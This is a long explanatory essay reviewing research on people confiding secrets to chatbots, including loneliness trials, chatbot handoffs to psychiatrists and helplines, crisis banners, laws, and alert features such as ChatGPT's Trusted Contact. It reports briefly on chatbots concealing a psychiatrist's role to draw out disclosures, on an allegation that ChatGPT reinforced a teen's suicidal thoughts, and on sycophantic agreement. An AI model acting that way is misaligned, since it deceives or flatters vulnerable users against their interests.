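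Guingrich and Graziano found a similar mismatch between what people felt and how they scored on questionnaires. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives were not significantly different. Users who say that a chatbot has helped their friendships may be sincere, but their belief is weak evidence that it has.

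### Do the trials contradict each other?

Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on loneliness, while Fréget and colleagues found harm, but the two results are compatible. Of the 183 people who started Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, 155 finished. A trial that small would often miss effects below about 0.45 standard deviations, including a harm of the size that Fréget and colleagues planned to detect.

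The Replika trial is also a poor test of confiding, because the researchers asked the chatbot group, for security, to avoid disclosing sensitive or identifying information. Someone who followed that instruction couldn't mention a drinking problem, for example, during the three weeks.

The Replika and word-game groups did differ significantly on one measure, a five-point scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to. After a week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks but was no longer detectable after three. Chatting with Replika may have reminded people that they enjoy company, or left them wanting a better conversation. The scale can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't measure whether anyone went on to contact another person.

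Fang and colleagues came closer to testing disclosure itself, because they assigned some people to discuss personal topics and others to discuss impersonal ones. This made no significant difference to loneliness, and neither did the choice between text and voice. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group, but the researchers had not assigned the extra use, so these people may have chatted longer because they were already lonely. All 981 participants used a chatbot, which means that the trial can't show whether using one is better than using none. (Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.)

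Li and colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting a person. They built the chatbot to behave like an ideal supportive friend and asked students to send one meaningful message a day, some to the chatbot and others to a fellow student. A third group wrote a sentence a day in a journal. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students in both texting groups felt less negative right after texting. After two weeks, only those who had texted a student were less lonely. Those who had texted the chatbot were about as lonely as those who had kept a journal.

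The chatbot had shown more empathy, so its replies were probably not the problem. UBC's account suggests people also need to look after somebody else, since students were more likely to return kindness to a person than to the chatbot. "You never have the chance to give something back," Li said of talking to a machine. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not separately vary whether students could give support.

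A simpler explanation is that the students with a human partner had met somebody. Lila Metko notes in the newsletter BrainPost that these pairs met in person at the start of the study. A student in their first semester who gains an acquaintance on campus may well feel less lonely even if neither of them confides anything. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. The drinker already knows his wife, so he can't gain an acquaintance by telling her, and we may learn little from the result about what he would gain.

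Some experiments have found that talking to a machine helps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the journal version of a working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), reports that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than other activities. In another of their studies, an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. Self-disclosure alone didn't explain the improvement, and the researchers put more weight on whether people felt heard. These results may only reflect when the researchers measured loneliness. If a chatbot lifts people's mood for an hour, researchers will find a benefit if they ask during that hour, but may not if they ask at the end of the month.

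ReachMD, a medical education site, reports a 12-week trial in which anxiety was 2.17 points lower on the trial's scale with conversational AI than with face-to-face therapy, and 2.15 points lower than in a control group. This implies that the people who saw a therapist ended up no less anxious than the control group, a surprisingly poor result for therapy. The AI may have helped people a good deal, but the trial is weak evidence that it can replace a good therapist. Therapy did beat the control group on a measure of well-being, by about 3.4 points, and the AI did better still.

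### Do people who confide more in a chatbot feel worse?

Unlike most of the trials, surveys can include people who chose to confide in a machine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, and their well-being was about half a standard deviation lower than that of other users. The gap was wider among people more willing to disclose personal things to the chatbot.

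Stanford University (2026) calls the link between confiding in a chatbot and lower well-being striking because self-disclosure tends to go with greater well-being in human relationships. The link does not establish that confiding in the chatbot made people unhappy. Yutong Zhang, who led the study, compares AI companionship to a "social snack".

But the survey measured disclosure and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Unhappy people have more troubles to disclose. They may also have fewer people to tell, and Zhang and colleagues found that users with smaller social networks were both more willing to disclose to chatbots and more likely to want them for company. The researchers can adjust for network size, but a bereavement could still make someone with plenty of friends both unhappy and eager to talk.

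The contrast with human relationships has the same weakness, because people who confide in friends have friends, and that would make them happier on average even if confiding did nothing. The survey also found that more intensive use of Character.AI went with higher well-being overall, and with lower well-being only among people who used it for companionship.

A study that follows people over time can at least show what came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness may have led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. That agrees with the French trial. This still does not prove cause, since a man whose marriage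 is slowly failing might start using a chatbot in the spring and be lonelier by autumn because of the marriage alone.

### What confiding in a person does

Keeping a secret seems to hurt people mainly when they are alone with it. Slepian, Chun and Mason, who counted the kinds of secret people keep, also asked how often people had to hide a secret in conversation and how often they found themselves thinking about it at other times. People thought about their secrets more often than they had to hide them. Those who thought about them more reported lower well-being, while how often they hid them made little difference. By this account, the drinker suffers less from telling his wife he had "a couple of glasses" than from thinking later about the other seven.

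Michael Slepian and Edythe Moulton-Tetlock found in *Confiding Secrets and Well-Being* (2019) that people who had confided a secret felt better able to cope with it, and their minds wandered to it less. They still had to hide it from everybody else about as often. Much of this evidence is correlational, so some of the people who confided may have been coping better to begin with. If confiding does help by changing how people think about the secret, a chatbot might be able to provide some of that help. It could also make things worse if someone goes over the same fear with it every night and gets a new, sympathetic reply each time.

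In *The Disclosure Processes Model* (2010), Stephenie Chaudoir and Jeffrey Fisher give a fuller account, focusing on people who live with something stigmatized that others can't see, such as HIV or a history of mental illness. They propose that telling somebody can change a person's life in three ways. It can relieve the strain of holding back and bring social support. It also changes what other people know, which affects how they behave from then on.

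Chaudoir and Fisher wrote about human listeners, but their model also helps show what telling a machine lacks. A chatbot can probably relieve some of the strain of holding back, as Ho's experiment suggests. It can offer sympathy and information, which are part of social support, but it can't drive the drinker to an appointment or sit with him on a bad evening. Telling a chatbot also doesn't inform the people around him, so his wife will still open a bottle of wine with dinner, and his doctor will still prescribe as if he had two glasses a week.

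Some of what he would gain by telling a person therefore comes from giving up secrecy. His wife could stop buying wine and notice if he started drinking again. A doctor could examine him and prescribe something to make stopping safer. To get these benefits, he would have to give up the option of pretending he never said anything, which is part of what made the chatbot attractive. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that a conversation with a chatbot lacks the sense of being known by another person, which for the drinker would be both a benefit and a risk.

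Some people have no one suitable to tell. Some chatbot users interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* said they would rather talk to a friend or a mental health professional but didn't feel they could reach either. The researchers were often the first people they had told about their chatbot conversations. For these users, the realistic alternative to telling a chatbot is telling no one. Their first problem is that they have never told anyone, so Ho and her colleagues' result is more encouraging for them than the French trial.

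### When the listener reacts badly

The benefit of telling a person depends heavily on the reply. Chaudoir and Fisher make the confidant's reaction central to their model. They also expect people to do better when they disclose to gain something, such as closeness or help, than when they disclose to avoid something, such as being found out. People who are trying to avoid something tend to watch for rejection and may disclose in a way that makes a good response less likely. The conversation will probably go better if the drinker tells his wife because he wants her help than if he tells her because she has found the bottles.

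A bad reaction can do serious harm. Macmillan's *Disclosing Your Self to Others*, a textbook chapter, treats intimacy as dependent on both disclosure and a supportive response, and warns that ridicule or judgement can devastate a relationship. In *Talking About Sexual Assault* (2010), the psychologist Sarah Ullman reviews research, including her own, on what happens when people tell others that they have been sexually assaulted. Many are blamed or disbelieved, or the listener starts making decisions for them. Survivors who meet such reactions tend to have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Supportive reactions have a weaker and less consistent link with recovery, so the harm from a bad reaction may be greater than the benefit of a supportive one.

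Researchers can't assign people to receive cruel replies to an account of rape, so this evidence is correlational too. Survivors with worse symptoms may tell more people and so get more bad reactions, or may remember the bad ones better. But Ho's dissertation supports the same conclusion for milder troubles, because Ho varied the kind of reply in an experiment and people's immediate reactions depended on it.

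A well-built chatbot has an advantage here because it is unlikely to sneer at the drinker or tell his brother, but it may fail him by agreeing too readily. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues suggested that an AI might take the user's side in a conflict and so reinforce a grievance that the two people could otherwise have resolved. If the drinker complains that his wife nags him about alcohol, a good friend might point out that she has a reason to. A sympathetic reply about feeling criticized could please him but make it harder for him to tell her the truth.

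Bad reactions also complicate the general finding that people who confide are better off, because people tend to choose confidants they expect to be kind. Someone who has told no one may be shy, or may have judged correctly that nobody available would take it well. The benefits that Slepian and Moulton-Tetlock found among people who had confided may therefore be larger than those the drinker would get if he were persuaded to confide.

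### Telling a person after telling a machine

None of these trials tested whether it helps to tell a person something after telling a machine. Researchers assigned people to use a chatbot, to use it in a particular way, or to text somebody else instead. They did not take people who had confided only in a chatbot and randomly encourage some of them to confide in a human as well. The French researchers never saw what people told the AI, and their planned social outcomes are meals alone, meetings, satisfaction with relationships and having someone to rely on, which don't show whether a participant confided in anyone. The trials also did not directly measure whether people went on to seek help.

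The missing experiment could come out either way. Typing "I'm scared I can't stop" might give the drinker words he can later use with his wife, or it might relieve him enough that he no longer feels he has to tell her. Fréget and colleagues allowed for both possibilities, and the fall in time spent with other people suggests that some users replaced company with the chatbot. But nobody asked those users to do anything except talk to an AI. A chatbot that suggested calling a friend at the end of each conversation might have had a different effect.

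Even without that experiment, the research gives some reason to expect a benefit from telling someone who is kind or can offer practical help, and much less reason to expect one from telling just anybody. Whom the drinker tells may matter more than whether he told a chatbot first.

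## Can a chatbot bring people to tell a person, and what happens when it tries?

When a chatbot asked healthy student volunteers to share what they had told it with a psychiatrist, most agreed. Getting people in a crisis to contact a helpline is harder. In one trial, short messages about people's reasons for not calling raised the share who sought help by a few percentage points, but a similar trial found no increase. Companies have since built features that alert a friend or parent directly, but they have published almost nothing about what happens after an alert.

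What the drinker has told a chatbot can reach a person in two ways. In a handoff, he tells the person himself. The chatbot may suggest telling his wife, help him work out what to say and even draft the message, but he decides whether to send it. In an escalation, the system or the company that runs it informs someone. He may have agreed to this beforehand, for example by naming his brother as the person to alert, or the company may act without asking him.

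In a handoff, the user can pick a listener who is likely to be kind and leave out whatever he likes. An escalation can bring help when he is in no state to ask for it, but the possibility of being reported also gives him a reason not to confide in the machine.

### A psychiatrist in the fourth week

The closest test of a handoff from chatbot to person came in the last week of the Japanese experiment in which chatbots talked about themselves. Lee, Yamashita and Huang published this part in 2020, and Lee's dissertation describes it at length. The 47 students had chatted with their bots for three weeks and did not know what the fourth would involve.

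The bot then introduced a psychiatrist, Dr. Yamamoto, as a friendly and reliable person. It said he could use their answers to understand students' mental health and could help them with their own problems if needed. Each day it showed them two or three of their earlier answers to sensitive questions. They could share an answer unchanged, edit it first or withhold it, and they knew there was no penalty for refusing.

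| How much the chatbot revealed about itself | Answers shared | Answers with something cut | Answers with something added or clarified | Trust in the psychiatrist, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 19% | 8% | 5.0 |
| A little | 91% | 8% | 10% | 5.1 |
| A lot | 93% | 6% | 14% | 6.1 |

Students in every group shared more than nine in ten of their answers. When they cut something, it was usually how they had felt. One student had told the chatbot about a professor who threatened his grade, demanded more work than anyone could do and left him exhausted. The psychiatrist got a version saying the student had experienced academic harassment, reported it and received some advice. If the drinker edited his own message this way, he might keep the nine drinks but would cut the fear. A doctor could still use what was left, but it would be less intimate than what the drinker told the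 machine.

Some students cut details they considered too private or thought a psychiatrist wouldn't need. Others didn't want to speak badly of friends or parents to a stranger. Those who added detail mostly wanted to make sure the psychiatrist understood them.

More than 80% of the students said sensitive questions were easier to discuss with a chatbot than with a human. They didn't have to worry about a reaction, and they had time to think before replying. Several would still have preferred a person, partly because a face and a tone of voice show whether the listener has understood.

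The students who held answers back had reasons that a better-designed chatbot might not remove. One saw no point in consulting a psychiatrist while healthy. Another didn't know whether Dr. Yamamoto was qualified and would not trust him "unless he was introduced to me by my best friend." People who do share may be trusting someone other than the chatbot. Students whose bot had revealed nothing tended to see it as a questionnaire, and some shared their answers because they trusted the research team.

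The students whose chatbot revealed the most trusted the psychiatrist significantly more than those whose chatbot revealed nothing. Lee suggests that trust in a chatbot can transfer to a person it introduces. But this chatbot had also been mentioning Dr. Yamamoto in its small talk for three weeks, as somebody it admired and had learned from. The trust could have come from those remarks, from the chatbot's stories about itself or from both, and Lee acknowledges that the experiment can't separate them. (Whether such remarks are manipulative is a separate question.)

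The gap between 19% and 8% in how much students cut is also less reliable than it looks, because each group had only 15 or 16 people. If they all reviewed about the same number of answers, two students who trimmed every one of theirs would be enough to produce it.

Six students in the high-disclosure group said the request surprised them. One felt offended at first, because she had thought the conversation was between her and the chatbot and had told it "a lot of secrets," but she calmed down and shared her answers. Lee had deliberately kept the psychiatrist's role quiet so students wouldn't hold back, and warns that this kind of design can lead people to reveal weaknesses that somebody could later abuse. An honest chatbot would have told students about the psychiatrist in the first week, though they might then have disclosed less.

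Asking did not seem to damage the students' relationship with the chatbot. They trusted it about as much afterwards as before, and Lee found no significant change in how deeply they disclosed. But with only 47 people, the study could have missed a moderate change. For the sensitive questions, Lee compared the same answers before and after editing, and students left most of them unchanged, so the average depth could hardly have moved.

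The study also made sharing unusually easy. Lee screened out people with serious psychological distress and paid each participant $185. All of them knew from the start that researchers would see their conversations. They also never met the psychiatrist, so they didn't have to see his reaction or live with it, as the drinker would have to with his wife's.

### A chatbot on the way to a therapist

A much larger result comes from NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves on its websites, usually by filling in a form. Some services have added a chatbot, Limbic Access, that asks for the same details in conversation, along with standard symptom questions that patients would normally answer later. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, the chatbot attaches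 the answers to the referral record. Patients therefore tell a machine about their symptoms first, but they know they are asking for a human therapist.

In a 2024 study in Nature Medicine, Habicht and colleagues compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept the form. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives the referral counts for the three months before and after. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the services with the chatbot, and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others. The study reports increases of 15% and 6%, although the first pair of numbers is an increase of 17.5%. If referrals to the services with the chatbot had grown only as fast as referrals to the others, those services would have had about 3,500 fewer, or roughly 250 fewer each.

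The increase was larger among groups that have often had trouble getting therapy. Referrals of Asian and Black patients rose by 39% and 40% in the services with the chatbot, compared with 8% and 4% elsewhere. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179%, compared with a fall of 5% elsewhere, but a percentage that large can come from a small number of people.

Habicht and colleagues did not assign the chatbot at random. They matched the services on earlier referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, which rules out some other explanations but not all. For instance, a service that had just bought a chatbot may also have advertised itself more. Limbic Access is a commercial product, and some of the researchers who have evaluated it helped to develop it.

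Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the ordinary web form involved no human either, so the absence of a human does not seem enough to explain the increase. She suggests that the chatbot seemed to keep people company through a long list of difficult questions, and that many would otherwise have given up. In their feedback, some patients mentioned the absence of a human as an advantage, and non-binary people did so more often than men and women. Patients also wrote that the process had made them realize they needed treatment, and Asian and Black patients said so more often than white patients. These comments averaged only 51 characters, so they are weak evidence of patients' reasons.

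Sin mainly asks what happened after the referral. Waiting times did not change significantly, and the number of clinical assessments apparently did not fall. But a referral is only a request to talk to somebody, so more referrals don't show that more people got better.

The people in this study had also already gone to a therapy service's website, while the drinker who asks a general chatbot why he sleeps badly has not decided to see anyone. Limbic Access may be good at helping people follow through once they have started to seek help, so the result may not apply to him.

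### Answering people's reasons for not calling

People in a crisis often don't use the helpline numbers they see. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested whether a few automated messages could change that. They worked with Koko, an app on which people post about stressful situations and other users help them see those situations differently. Morris co-founded the company.

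In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned each new user to one of two versions of the app. Software and human moderators picked out 1,580 people whose posts suggested a risk of serious physical harm, usually from themselves. All of them saw a list of crisis services. In one version, the bot then asked how likely they were to use the services. Among those who later answered a follow-up question, only 22% had said "very likely".

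The bot showed everyone else a menu of possible reasons. Just over half said that they only wanted to chat, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense. The bot answered each reason with a short reply. For example, it told people who were worried about the police being called that emergency visits follow fewer than 1% of calls.

Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the people who had received the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of those who had seen only the list. But nearly six in ten people never answered. If none of them tried a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, which means the messages led about one more person in 23 to try one.

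An effect of that size could still matter, because the messages cost almost nothing to send. But the figures come from what people told the same bot that had just encouraged them, so social desirability bias may have inflated the effect. The bot had also asked only one group how likely they were to call, and the question alone may have prompted some of them to do so. People who opened more of the replies were no more likely to use a service, which gives some support to that explanation.

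*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes a Dutch trial inspired by Koko's. The national helpline, 113, offers an anonymous online test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of the people who take it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial included 1,222 people with severe scores who had not said they were very likely to make contact. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message addressing that reason, with quotations from counsellors and somebody who had sought help, and the other half read the usual general advice.

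| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| People included in the main result | 652 of 1,580 | 772 of 1,222 |
| What the comparison group got | A list of crisis services | A question about their reason, then general advice |
| What the researchers counted | People who said they had tried a service | People who used a link to the helpline |
| Result with messages about people's reasons | 48.9% | 33.1% |
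| Result without them | 39.8% | 35.7% |

The tailored messages did not lead more people to use the link. Slightly fewer used it, but that difference could easily be chance. But people who read the messages said they were somewhat more likely to contact the helpline later (2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). The helpline is anonymous, so nobody can check whether they did.

The two results may be compatible. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to think about why they weren't calling. If Koko's effect came mainly from asking people about their reasons, and not from the replies, it would disappear in a comparison like this one. The different measures of success could also explain the results, because saying yes to a bot is easier than pressing a button that connects to a counsellor. The button is the better measure, so the Dutch result should make us less confident in Koko's.

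About a third of each Dutch group used the link, far more than the usual share who visit the contact page. At the end of the trial, everyone saw two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. A simple choice at the right moment may therefore lead more people to the helpline than a carefully written argument would. But the participants had volunteered for research and may have been more willing to talk than most people.

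The most common reason in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." Koko's researchers had also come across a version of this reason, but deliberately left it out of their menu because they couldn't know whether a user was wrong to think it, and didn't want to tell someone in distress that they were mistaken. The drinker would probably give the same reason. If he has told a chatbot about the nine drinks, it has more information than Koko did, so it could at least truthfully tell him that a doctor would want to hear about them.

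Both trials also direct people to strangers. A helpline counsellor can listen to him, perhaps very well, but his wife and his doctor still won't know.

### Crisis banners and the laws that require them

The most common product for people at risk is a list of places to call, much like the one Koko's comparison group saw. Anthropic runs a small AI model that scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds any, a banner offers ways to chat with a trained professional or call a helpline. The list comes from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide, so some novelists will see it. They can easily ignore it, which is an advantage of a handoff over an alert to a parent.

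Anthropic also trains Claude itself to point people towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. It has published how often its models respond appropriately in tests, but not how often users follow the banner to a counsellor. Koko's results give a rough idea of how many people use a list of services. At least 16% of its comparison group said they had tried one, and the true share could be much higher because most people didn't answer. But these people were using a mental health app, and someone who came to Claude for help with a spreadsheet may be less inclined to call.

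Two American states now require referrals of this kind. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and then to refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. California's law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It requires companies to have and publish a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis line.

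Both laws require the company to show the user where to find help, and the user decides whether to call. They don't require the company to tell a relative. They also don't require a referral for a drinking problem or a violent marriage unless the user mentions suicide or self-harm, so the drinker's message about being scared wouldn't require one.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, which is more than most of them publish today. But the count will not show how many users called after receiving a referral.

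### Trusted Contact

OpenAI offers adults an opt-in feature that goes further than a banner. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 7 May, and a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, gives the details.

Suppose the drinker opens his settings and names his brother as his contact. The brother receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. If he declines or forgets, the drinker can choose another adult, but can have only one contact at a time.

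Months later, the drinker writes to ChatGPT about killing himself. Software flags the conversation, and ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his brother. It encourages him to get in touch with his brother first and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If they see a serious safety concern, the brother gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks him to check in. It contains no part of the chat, so the brother won't learn about the drinking unless the drinker tells him.

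The feature therefore tries a handoff before an escalation. The user has agreed to escalation in advance, knows when it may happen, and has chosen who will be told. Choosing the person may be the most valuable of these, because so much depends on how the listener reacts. OpenAI recommends talking to the person before adding them, and its message to the contact includes advice on how to have the conversation. It also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

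The user has to set this up beforehand, however, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that this may be difficult for a person already in crisis. By inviting his brother, the drinker also discloses that he might one day need this sort of help. That step may be easy mainly for people who least need the feature, while people who have told nobody anything may find it as hard as the conversation it is meant to prepare for.

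The feature also covers few of the things that people tell only to a machine. In May, OpenAI described the trigger as self-harm that raises a serious safety concern, but its help page mentions only suicide, so it isn't clear whether the feature would respond to somebody who cuts themselves but does not want to die. Debt, addiction and abuse do not trigger it on their own. This limit is sensible, since few people would confide in a chatbot that might contact a relative about their debts. But it leaves ChatGPT able only to suggest telling someone about most of these things.

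Detection software will also miss some crises and raise some false alarms. When Koko's researchers tested their software in 2017, it missed more than a third of the posts that trained people had judged to be crises, and about one in ten of the posts it flagged were not crises. Current models are probably much better. OpenAI's human reviewers should catch many of the false alarms, but they can't catch the crises the software misses because they only see conversations it has flagged. OpenAI warns contacts that a message may not reflect what the person is feeling.

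In its announcement and help page, OpenAI does not say how many adults have named a contact, how many messages it has sent, how many contacts got in touch, or whether anyone was safer as a result. No study of the feature's effects appears to have been published. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If only a small share of them have a contact, the feature could reach very few of the people it is for, even if it worked perfectly.

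### Alerts to parents and the police

Trusted Contact grew out of a similar feature for teenagers. *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* (heise) reports that OpenAI introduced protections for young users in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI disputes. Parents who link their account to their child's can now receive an alert when the child shows signs of acute distress. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended these alerts in July 2026 to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence.

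An adult chooses who receives the alert, but a teenager's alert goes to the parent who linked the account. Many parents will respond well, and they can do more than a helpline can, such as remove pills from the house or find a therapist. But the parent may be the person the teenager is hiding from. If a girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because of what her father does to her, an alert to her father could put her in more danger.

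The only published test of the alerts suggests that they rarely arrive. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tried 450 prompts about teenagers' safety and triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the prompts warranted an alert, since many would not. Still, it gives parents who have linked the accounts a reason not to assume that no alert means no problem.

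When chatbot companies escalate a case without the user's agreement, they mostly refer it to the police. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is rising. They also can't tell how many of the people involved were dangerous, or what happened when officers contacted them. OpenAI is due to begin reporting regularly in early 2027.

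## Should an AI encourage people to tell someone?

When a user confides something serious that they seem to have told nobody else, a chatbot should usually ask whether anyone knows, and offer to help if they would like to tell a person. It should seldom urge them to, and with some secrets it should only listen. No trial has compared these responses, so the case for encouragement rests mainly on an argument with five premises:

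1. The user has told the system something that no human knows.
2. A human could help in ways the system can't.
3. The user would want that help if they thought it over.
4. Encouragement makes the user more likely to get it.
5. The cost to the user is small.

If all five are true, and a chatbot ought to help people get what they would want on reflection when it can easily do so, then the system should encourage the user to tell someone. Unlike a diary, a chatbot replies to the drinker, so the company that makes it has to decide how it should respond to "I'm scared I can't stop", and leaving other people out of every reply is also a decision. This is the weakness in a possible objection, that a chatbot is only a tool and has no more duty to mention the drinker's wife than a diary has.

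### Three people with a secret

The premises concern one person and one secret, so the argument can work for one user and fail for another. For example, a woman with untreated depression may have told a chatbot, but no doctor, that she has felt hopeless for months. She is close to her sister, who could notice that she has stopped eating properly, make an appointment for her and sit with her in the waiting room. A doctor could then examine her and offer treatment. Telling her sister would be awkward and would worry the sister, but those are small drawbacks. The first premise is less certain than it looks, because the chatbot has only the woman's account. She hasn't mentioned telling anybody, but her sister may have guessed long ago.

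Her depression also makes it hard to judge what she would want on reflection. Depression often convinces people that nothing will help, so if she sees no point in telling her sister, the illness may be the reason. A chatbot could reasonably raise the subject again another day. But it could blame any refusal on depression, and then she would have no way to say no. A better reason to raise it again would be something she has said herself, such as that she misses talking honestly to her sister.

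There is little evidence that encouragement would work. Most of the students in Lee's study agreed to share their answers with a psychiatrist, and Koko's messages seemed to lead a few more people to try a crisis service, though similar messages in the Dutch trial did not. None of these studies tested encouragement to talk to a relative, such as a sister.

A gay boy of 15 whose father has said he would throw out a gay son could lose his home if he told his parents. A friend, a teacher he trusts or a helpline for gay teenagers might help a great deal with his fear and loneliness. Even telling a friend is risky, though, because she may tell her mother, who may know his. On reflection, he might be glad for one safe person to know but appalled if his father found out. Being gay, unlike depression, doesn't call for treatment, so a chatbot that gave both users the same advice would insult him as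 well as put him in danger.

A chatbot can't take a father's threat into account if his teenage son hasn't mentioned it. "Have you talked to your parents?" is therefore a dangerous default response to a teenager's secret, even if it would do no harm in most families.

The third person is a married man of 60 who had an affair 25 years ago. It ended, nobody found out, and he wants to think aloud about what it meant. An old friend might offer some perspective, but the man has no problem that needs solving and hasn't asked for help. If he told his wife, she would bear much of the harm.

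She may have a right to know, but the five premises are about what would help him, not what he owes her. A chatbot that urged him to confess so that he would feel better would be recommending his relief even though it would hurt her. His case would be different if he returned to the subject of the affair every night for months. Slepian and his colleagues found that people who think about their secrets more report lower well-being, and by then he might want help from a therapist.

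### Objections to encouragement

Many people will find this paternalistic. Adults are entitled to decide who knows about their lives. The drinker knows his wife far better than a chatbot that has read a few paragraphs about her, and he may have considered telling her many times. If the chatbot nudges him anyway, a company is putting its view that people should confide in each other ahead of his own view of a good life. The same model talks to hundreds of millions of people, so it can spread that view much further than a relative could. Some of those people are private by temperament, and confiding may not improve their lives.

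This is a strong objection to pressure, but it gives little reason for a chatbot not to ask the drinker whether anyone else knows. The question leaves him all his options, and he may think of one he had overlooked. Friends often ask each other such things, but a friend who asked every evening would soon be a nuisance, so the chatbot has to accept his answer. If he says he doesn't want to tell anyone, it should drop the subject unless something important changes, for instance if he starts having blackouts.

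Unkind or dangerous listeners are a more serious problem, because the user can't take a disclosure back. The research on sexual assault that Sarah Ullman reviewed suggests that a bad reaction may do more harm than a supportive one does good. Suppose a kind reaction would do one unit of good and a cruel one four units of harm (the numbers are invented). Telling someone then does more good than harm on average only if the chance of a kind reaction is above 80%. If the cruel reaction means losing a home, and we count that as 20 units of harm, the chance has to be above about 95%. The sister may well be likely enough to react kindly to meet the 80% threshold, but the boy's father falls short of 95%.

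Gentle encouragement does less harm than encouragement that persuades everyone, but it may still lead some boys to tell a violent father. A chatbot should help the user choose whom to tell. It could ask how a particular person reacted to somebody else's bad news, or how they talk about gay people on television. It could also suggest telling part of the story first. All this depends on the user's account, which may be wrong. The depressed woman may underestimate her sister's kindness, and a lonely teenager may be too hopeful about a friend.

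Some users have nobody suitable to tell. "Talk to someone you trust" may be useless to a widower who has outlived his friends, and it may hurt him by reminding him that they are gone. In *The human advantage we’re not leveraging*, Julia Freeland Fisher similarly criticizes the usual response to loneliness, which is to tell people to solve it by themselves. She notes that the students who texted each other in Li and colleagues' trial didn't have to find a partner, because the researchers introduced them and required them to take part. Afterwards, 33% kept in touch with their human partner, while 14% kept chatting with the bot.

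A chatbot can help a little with connecting people to someone they could tell. It can find a support group that meets nearby on Tuesdays, or a doctor who is taking new patients, and either suggestion is more useful than "tell someone". If a person really has nobody to tell, the argument for encouraging them to do so fails for now, and the chatbot should keep listening.

Even good advice can feel like a dismissal. Someone may spend an hour finding words for the worst thing in their life, then get back one sentence of sympathy and a phone number. They may conclude that even a machine wants to be rid of them, and may also suspect that the company is protecting itself from a lawsuit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, raises a related worry about training. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help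 in every emotional conversation, it might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

Referring someone to other help is dismissive mainly when it replaces the conversation. OpenAI (2025) makes this distinction in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user begins, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one." The approved reply acknowledges the person's pain, suggests talking to somebody they trust, and then gives crisis numbers. In mental health discussions, the model should "never change or quit the conversation". So a chatbot should respond to the depressed woman's hopelessness before it mentions her sister, and should keep talking with her whether or not she agrees to call.

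Encouraging people to tell someone could also drive them away. They confide in machines partly because nothing happens afterwards. If a chatbot responds to every confidence by asking who else knows, it starts to resemble the people they were avoiding, and those with the most to hide may leave first. They won't necessarily tell a person instead, so they could end up confiding in no one. The company might not notice, because it can be hard to tell whether a user has stopped confiding or just has nothing to confide.

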